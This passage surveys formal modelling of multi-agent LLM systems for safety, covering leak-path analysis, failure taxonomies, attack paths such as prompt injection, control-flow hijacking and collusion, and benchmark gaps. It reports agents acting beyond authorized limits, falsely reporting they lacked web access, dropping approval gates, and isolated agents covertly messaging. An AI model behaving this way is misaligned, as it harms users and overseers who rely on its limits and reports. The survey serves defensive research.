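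Most of the analysis uses fixed rules. A language model handles questions the rules can't settle, such as whether a condition in the code is a privilege check, but it can't override what the rules have established. When the tool first labels data sources, the language model may mark a source as more sensitive than the rules do, but never less. Its mistakes at this stage can therefore add false alarms but can't hide a secret that the rules found.

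The team tested the results against 24 agents that people had annotated by hand. The score, called macro-F1, combines how many reported properties were right with how many true ones the method found:

| Method | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Rules and language model together | 98.3% |
| Rules alone | 93.4% |
| Language model alone, best of 12 set-ups for each agent | 81.4% |

The test set of 24 agents has only ten original agents, and the other 14 are copies of those ten with a leak added. On the ten unmodified agents, the combined method scored 97.3%.

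Santra and colleagues then ran the tool on 43 public agents and reported 1,920 vulnerable paths. They reviewed the 123 most serious by hand and found that each exists in the code. An AI agent judged the rest. In 1,692 of the 1,920 paths, outside text can reach a language model and might act as an instruction.

The number is large because ACaM models free choice, assuming that once one tool's output has reached the language model, any other tool may receive it. Almost every agent that reads web pages has such a route. The paths show where an attack could enter, but not how often a language model would follow the attacker's instruction.

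ACaM traces connections through a graph and doesn't search global states, so it would not find a failure that depends on timing, such as the shared-account overdraft. But a modeller could use the graph as a list of variables and actions to include. The list has gaps because the tool reads only Python, cannot inspect remote services, and may miss a secret file if the program builds the file's name while running.

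### Testing whether a model fits

Trace validation means comparing a model with logs from the real system, as AWS does with PObserve. Cheng and colleagues score a model by the share of the code's actions that appear in the logs without a mismatch. They use a language model to match names in the model to those in the code, because the two often differ.

Trace validation catches a model that leaves out something the real system does. This error matters most for free choice, because a "safe" verdict is unreliable if the real agents can take a step that is missing from the model. Trace validation doesn't catch a model that allows too much, since a model in which anything can happen accepts every log. Checking invariants can catch that error, but it misses models that allow too little, since a model in which nothing can happen satisfies every safety property. SysMoBench therefore uses both tests.

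Logs record only what has already happened. If agent B has never opened the shared folder, comparing the model with the logs won't show that the model lacks that step. A modeller can cover some of these cases by deliberately running the system in unusual ways, for example by having a test script make every tool call that B's permissions allow.

Adding a deliberate fault to the model tests whether the search can find harm. Suppose the office repairs its gateway so that it also tracks copies of the payroll file, and the search now finds no leak. The modeller can delete the gateway from the model and search again. If the search still finds no leak, something other than the gateway is preventing it. For example, the model may contain no outsider who could receive an email.

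Santra and colleagues tested ACaM in a similar way, by planting leaks in real code. They scored each reconstructed leak on seven facts, including the secret, the tool that starts the leak and the path between them. ACaM averaged 0.980, and the better of two language models working alone averaged 0.903. The difference was mainly in the path, which the language models got at least partly wrong in 40% of cases and ACaM in 7%. But the team planted kinds of leak that it already knew about, so ACaM may score lower on unfamiliar ones.

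Modellers should also check that harmless runs remain possible, as Doshi and colleagues did for the calendar agent. In Frozen Lake, they would check that the agent can reach the frisbee, and in the office, that A can still email a customer after the repair. When the agents are modelled with free choice, passing this check shows only that success is possible, so modellers still need ordinary tests to measure how often the agents succeed.

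A model can pass all of these tests and still omit a channel that appears in neither the logs nor the available code. For example, a remote tool might store what one agent sends it and return it to another.

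## Observed multi-agent failures and what a model must contain to reach them

Modellers can also use failures that have already happened to find gaps in a model. The modeller writes an unsafe predicate for the outcome of a known failure and runs the search. If the search can't reach that outcome, the model lacks something that the real system had, such as a store or a retry. Adding it may also let the search find failures that nobody has seen yet, because the same store or retry can contribute to those too.

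### What goes wrong in multi-agent runs

The MAST collection that Khan drew on began as an attempt to list the ways multi-agent systems fail. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) had six people annotate more than 200 traces from seven open-source frameworks, and identified 14 failure modes. The annotators often disagreed at first about which modes a trace showed, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.24 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). After they rewrote the definitions, kappa rose to 0.88.

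| Category | Share of failures | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Specification issues | 41.77% | An agent repeats a step or doesn't know when to stop |
| Misalignment between agents | 36.94% | An agent withholds information or ignores what another tells it |
| Task verification | 21.30% | A run ends too early, or a check gives the wrong answer |

The systems ran on GPT-4o and Claude 3 and failed 41% to 87% of their tasks. Systems running on newer language models would probably fail less often. A failure here is any run that doesn't achieve its task, so most of the 14 failure modes aren't harms in themselves, but they could lead to harm.

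The collection has since grown to 1,642 traces, according to *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026). Later work also shows that the counts are weak evidence of causes. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied the MAST labels to newer models. With Gemini 3 Flash, repeated steps appeared in 71% of failed runs but also in 59% of successful ones. Incorrect verification distinguished the two much better, appearing in 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones. *MAESTRO* (2026) reports that failed runs often finish without any error signal, and that language model judges disagreed about what had gone wrong.

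Rare failures are easy to miss. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) sorted 3,211 failed runs under 26 detailed labels. Random samples of 50 runs contained 80.8% of the labels on average, so a modeller who read 50 logs would miss about five of them. Even samples of 2,000 runs didn't always contain all 26.

MAST covers agents that work for one person or organisation. Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?*, studied agents that represent different parties, such as a buyer and a seller. Each agent had its own files and credentials and could reach the others only through a message service. The team recorded more than 2,500 runs of 488 scenarios with recent models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and found 20 failure modes. No agent in any run fetched a document again or repeated a query to check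 another agent's factual claim. These runs therefore don't support a model that assumes agents catch one another's mistakes.

Deliberate attacks add further failures. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK* (short for "systematisation of knowledge"), reviewed 197 works on the security of multi-agent systems and found eight recurring attack paths:

| Path | What happens |
|---|---|
| Combination | Inputs that look harmless one by one become harmful together |
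| Spread | A compromise of one agent reaches others or stays in memory |
| Routing | An attacker changes who talks to whom, or who does what |
| Group decisions | Agents collude, or mislead the others before a vote |
| Steering | Other agents or stored data redirect an agent's goal |
| Leakage | Private information reaches an agent that shouldn't have it |
| Delegation | Handoffs carry an attacker's text to a powerful tool |
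| Shared resources | One agent blocks something that the others depend on |

The evidence for steering and shared resources is sparse. In their review, Yang and colleagues also warn that a failure in a multi-agent system may not depend on the agents interacting. One test is to remove the connection between the agents and see whether the failure persists. In a model, this means deleting an action and searching again, which is often much easier than rebuilding the real system.

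### What the model must contain

A search can reach the failures that researchers have observed or demonstrated only if the model includes the parts of the real system that produce them.

#### Stores, tools and the origin of data

First, a model needs a variable for the shared store, like the cache in the three-agent example. In some of the attacks that Yang and colleagues describe, false information spreads through the agents' memories and continues to affect the agents after its source is gone. A model that contains only messages can't reach this failure, because it retains nothing once the agents have read a message and the sender has been removed.

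Unofficial channels are harder to include because no design document lists them. METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had exchanged messages during the July attack on Hugging Face. A cautious modeller starts by assuming that every agent can message every other, and removes a connection only with good evidence that it can't exist.

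Tools often do more than their names suggest. Shekkizhar and colleagues observed an agent that said it had no web access because its browser tool was switched off, although it could fetch pages with a shell script. Other agents tended to accept false reports of this kind and stop trying. If the formal model leaves out the shell's web access, the agent's report is true in that model, and checking can't reveal the failure. Checking would also miss any leak through the shell, which matters more for safety.

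The model must also record where data came from. In a control-flow hijacking attack, text from outside the system passes between agents that trust one another until it reaches one that can run code or send email. Each handoff looks valid to the agent that receives it. If the model records only a task and its immediate sender, no predicate can distinguish the final request from one that the user wanted. Each item therefore needs a label for its origin, and every action that copies, shortens or translates the item must specify what happens to that label.

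#### Authority and new agents

An agent's permissions can remain valid after the task they were granted for ends. In the MCP trace that Zheng and colleagues found, a session closes but its credential stays valid. A modeller might write an "end task" action that also clears the agent's permissions, because that is what should happen, but then the model could not reach this failure. Permissions need a separate variable that only an action representing a real revocation can clear.

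Authority can also change when agents delegate tasks. In Shekkizhar and colleagues' runs, delegated tasks lost limits such as price ceilings and renewal caps, and agents then did things that nobody had authorized. The search can reach this outcome only if the model represents the limits separately from the task, so that an agent can pass on the task without them.

New agents can disrupt a system that worked before. In scenarios where specialists joined over time, the newcomers often disrupted the routing of requests, and some teams kept asking one another questions and never submitted anything. A model with a fixed set of agents can't show a newcomer causing this. A finite model can include new agents by starting with a few inactive ones and adding an action that activates them. That action must specify what a new agent inherits, since a compromise may survive in inherited memory or permissions.

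Creating agents can also invalidate a guarantee that depends on the share of malicious agents. Some voting protocols are safe as long as fewer than a third of the members are malicious. Two malicious members out of seven is within this limit, but an attacker who can add one more raises the share to three out of eight, which exceeds it.

#### Delays, retries and crashes

Lead agents in the same study routinely submitted their work before the agents they had contacted replied, and did so more often in larger teams. A model in which every message gets an instant answer can't reach this failure. If replies can be delayed, four contacted agents give 16 combinations of who has replied, and all four have replied in only one of them.

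Retries need the possibility of failure. Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Do Not Stop*, searched the code of 6,549 agent projects for loops without an effective limit. Their tool reported 74, and manual review confirmed 68 of these in 47 projects:

| Loop | Confirmed cases |
|---|---|
| Retrying after an error | 17 |
| Repeated tool calls | 16 |
| Conversation between agents with no turn limit | 14 |
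| Workflow that returns to an earlier step | 9 |
| Message that triggers the same process again | 7 |
| Other delegation or evaluation loops | 5 |

In one project, a planner keeps asking a language model for a plan until the program can parse the answer. If every call in the formal model succeeds, the planner stops after one pass. The search finds the endless loop only if the formal model allows the answer to be malformed every time. The team found these loops by reading code, so it counted loops that could run endlessly, whether or not they ever had.

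An ordinary search for unsafe states can catch such a loop if the predicate is "more than three calls". A low limit like three keeps the trace short.

A modeller can also search for a run that returns to an earlier state, but this fails if the message history keeps growing. In an assistant published by NVIDIA, the program responds to an empty answer by adding a corrective message to the history and trying again. Each retry lengthens the history, so the search finds no repeated state even if the retries never end. If the modeller leaves the history out of the model, the states repeat and the search can find the endless run.

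A model must include crashes to reach failures such as the data loss in DynamoDB. A crash might erase an agent's memory of a payment after the bank has made it, and the agent may pay again when it restarts.

#### Approvals and safeguards

Some of the delegated tasks that Shekkizhar and colleagues examined lost their approval gates, the points where an agent must wait for permission. A model that puts the gate into every payment action can't reach this failure. The modeller should let delegation drop the gate if nothing in the real software prevents it.

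There is less evidence about hasty approval. *Who Tests the Testers?* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2026) includes test cases in which users had given up the right to confirm a choice, but these are scenarios rather than observed incidents. The person in the model should still be able to approve anything, because if they approve only correct payments, the approval gate makes the system safe by assumption.

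The same applies to reviewers and monitors. In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) planted one error, an outdated notice about moving a data source, in the first agent's instructions in each of six frameworks. In five of them, every agent eventually relied on the error, including in some systems with a reviewer or quality-assurance agent. A model whose reviewer catches every mistake can't reach this result.

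Limits on loops can fail too. Hou and colleagues point out that a cap on an inner call doesn't stop the loop around it. The model should therefore apply the cap at the same point as the code does.

If a model lets every safeguard fail at any time, the search will find a route to harm in almost any useful system. The modeller learns more by limiting the number of failures, allowing none in the first search, one in the second, and so on until harm is reachable. If a single hasty approval is enough, the engineers know what to fix first. A design that reaches harm only through a hasty approval, a missed review and a crashed monitor is sturdier, provided one cause can't produce all three failures.

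### What a finite model can express

A finite model can represent some of these failures without losing much, others only as a rough yes or no, and some not at all.

| Failure | In a finite model |
|---|---|
| An agent submits work before the others reply | Yes |
| A credential stays valid after its session | Yes |
| Retries exceed a limit | Yes, usually with a smaller limit |
| A false claim convinces the group | Coarsely: each agent relies on it or doesn't |
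| An agent misreads a task | Coarsely: the meaning is intact or altered |
| True statements give a false impression | Coarsely, if the modeller adds a variable for the impression |
| An agent writes a poor report | No, except as an unexplained "good" or "bad" |
| A language model obeys hostile text 3% of the time | No, without probabilities |
| Data escapes through a channel that nobody listed | No |

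By a rough count, nine of MAST's 14 failure modes belong with the first group, including repeated steps, lost conversation history and runs that end too early. But incorrect verification, which best separated failed from successful runs in *Think Locally, Explain Globally*, belongs with the coarse ones. A finite model can include a check that gives the wrong answer, but it can't show why a language model misjudged a particular report.

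#### Persuasion as a yes-or-no variable

Xie and colleagues use such a coarse description for the spread of errors. Each agent either relies on the false claim or doesn't. They then add probabilities. If sᵢ(t) is the chance that agent i relies on the claim in round t, its chance in the next round is

sᵢ(t + 1) = (1 − δ) sᵢ(t) + (1 − sᵢ(t)) × [1 − ∏ⱼ (1 − β sⱼ(t))]

The product covers every agent j whose output agent i reads. β is the chance that an agent relying on the claim convinces a reader in one round, and δ is the chance that an agent drops the claim. The part in square brackets is the chance that at least one source convinces agent i.

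While few agents rely on the claim, the formula predicts growth if β × ρ > δ, where ρ is the spectral radius of the network, which measures how strongly influence feeds back through it. For agents that all read one another, the team estimated β at 0.37 and δ at 0.025. Even two agents that read each other are far above the threshold, because their ρ is 1.

The threshold can mislead in a strictly one-way chain. Nothing feeds back, so ρ is 0 and the formula predicts no growth, but the error can still pass from each agent to the next until it reaches the last. An ordinary search of reachable states would find that route.

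The search, in turn, does not show how likely a failure is. In LangGraph, one of the frameworks, a central agent coordinates several workers. An error planted in the central agent infected 100% of the system, while one planted in a worker had an infection rate of 9.7%. A permissive model lets the central agent accept any worker's claims, so the search finds a route to full infection from either starting point without distinguishing between them. Engineers would need the experimental infection rates to know which agent to protect first.

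A yes-or-no variable is enough if the unsafe outcome is a wrong payment that follows from the false claim. The search can show whether any check comes between the claim and the payment. It can't help the engineers write a correction that persuades the agents.

### Lists of tests

Developers usually test agents on a list of cases, called a benchmark. Chen and colleagues built a tool, SafeAudit, to find out what such lists miss. It tests single agents, but lists of tests for several agents can have the same kind of gap. The method has four steps:

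1. A language model turns each case in an existing benchmark into a "must" or "must not" rule that would have prevented the unsafe behavior.
2. An algorithm picks a small set of rules that covers the benchmark, and people remove duplicates.
3. A language model works out possible sequences of tool calls for the same tools and writes user requests that could lead to them.
4. The agent runs the new cases with the rules in its prompt. Cases that remain unsafe after all the rules have been added count as "uncovered".

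In one uncovered case, a user asks the agent to answer an email about an invoice and use the payment link in that email. The agent replies to the right email but takes the link from a different, possibly malicious email.

The main experiment used three benchmarks, 12 environments and three small language models. SafeAudit generated 500 cases for each environment. The uncovered share ranged from 5.6% to 78%, and was higher than with two other test-generation methods in 31 of 36 comparisons.

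The uncovered share includes both cases the benchmark missed, which no rule covers, and cases that stay unsafe because the agent ignores a rule that covers them. In the email environment, the share was 56.4% with GPT-4o-mini and 9.8% with GPT-5. Much of that difference probably comes from how well each model follows and generalizes rules.

The uncovered share, a percentage of all tests so far, also rose and then levelled off as the number of tests grew. Chen and colleagues take this as a sign of increasingly broad coverage, but a flat share means that new tests are still failing at about the same rate as the old ones. If the tests were running out of new kinds of failure, a count that included each kind only once would stop growing.

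TLC can complete its search of a bounded model. Chen and colleagues don't claim that their tests are complete, since the space of unsafe interactions has no limit. But their tests run a real agent, which can make mistakes that a modeller wouldn't think to allow. For example, a model of the invoice task might store only one payment link, so it couldn't represent an agent choosing the wrong one.

Both methods depend on a list of tools. If the list omits a tool, SafeAudit generates no workflow that uses it, and a model checker has no action for it. But test results can still improve a model. For example, after SafeAudit finds the wrong payment link, the modeller can add each link's origin to the model and let the agent choose any link. The model checker can then search for every way in which a wrong link leads to a payment, including routes through other agents.

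### Whether a model can capture the world

Critics of formal verification in AI safety object that a proof only establishes claims about symbols, so even a system with a flawless proof may still cause harm in the world in a way that the symbols don't describe. The checker reports the same success whether or not such an unmodelled route to harm exists.

The objection is strongest for harms that depend on how people's minds or bodies respond. To prove that a chatbot's answer will never mislead anyone, a modeller would need to know who will read it, what they already believe and where they will repeat it. For a harmful biological sequence, the model would have to predict effects in the human body, which requires the right laws and detailed measurements of the starting conditions. Somebody must also establish that the system in use is the one in the proof, because a company might change a tool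 after the check.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) argues for building explicit models anyway. It proposes a world model that describes what the AI's actions may cause, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that checks one against the other. The world model must include all future effects relevant to the specification and, where feasible, should err toward including too many possible effects.

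The model doesn't need a precise theory of human behavior, because it can leave people's choices open. It can also represent machines exactly and social behavior more loosely. Dalrymple and colleagues want people to be able to inspect the model or monitor it while the system runs, because its assumptions may hold only some of the time.

They give three replies to the claim that the world is too complex to model. First, a model can include uncertainty about itself. Second, an AI that could reliably carry out complicated harmful plans would show that sufficiently accurate prediction is possible. Third, every safety strategy rests on assumptions about the world, and an explicit model at least lets people check them.

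For the first reply, Dalrymple and colleagues offer a simple calculation. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a system that is proven safe in the model is safe in the world for n steps with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

With ε = 0.001, this is about 94% for 60 steps and 37% for 1,000. However, ε is hard to estimate. Engineers can measure how often a known sensor gives a wrong reading, but they have no such data for a channel that nobody has noticed. An attacker who finds such a channel can use it every time, so an error rate measured in ordinary use may be far too low.

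The second reply is weaker than it looks. An attacker needs to predict only one route that works, while a verifier has to cover all of them. The AI's predictions may also be in a form people can't inspect. And many of the failures in this section need no elaborate plan, since an agent can, for example, submit work too early by accident.

The third reply is the hardest for critics to answer. Tests also rest on assumptions, including which tools to try, which users to imagine and which judge to trust, so rejecting formal models doesn't remove the need to guess what might happen in the world. Still, a formal model makes explicit only what somebody wrote down. If the modeller leaves out a cache, the formulas won't include the assumption that there is no cache, and a reviewer who looks only at the formulas may not notice the omission. The modeller can partly correct this by listing the tools,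 stores and channels left out of the model and explaining why each was omitted.

The dispute is narrower for many AI agents than for the AI systems that worry both sides most. If the unsafe outcome is payroll data leaving a company's network, the model can stop at the network's edge and doesn't need to predict what a thief will do with the data. Engineers can also change the system to fit the model, for example by blocking every connection missing from the model, which is easier than describing every connection that might exist. But the block is another safeguard, so the model should include the possibility that it fails, and somebody has to test it on the real network.
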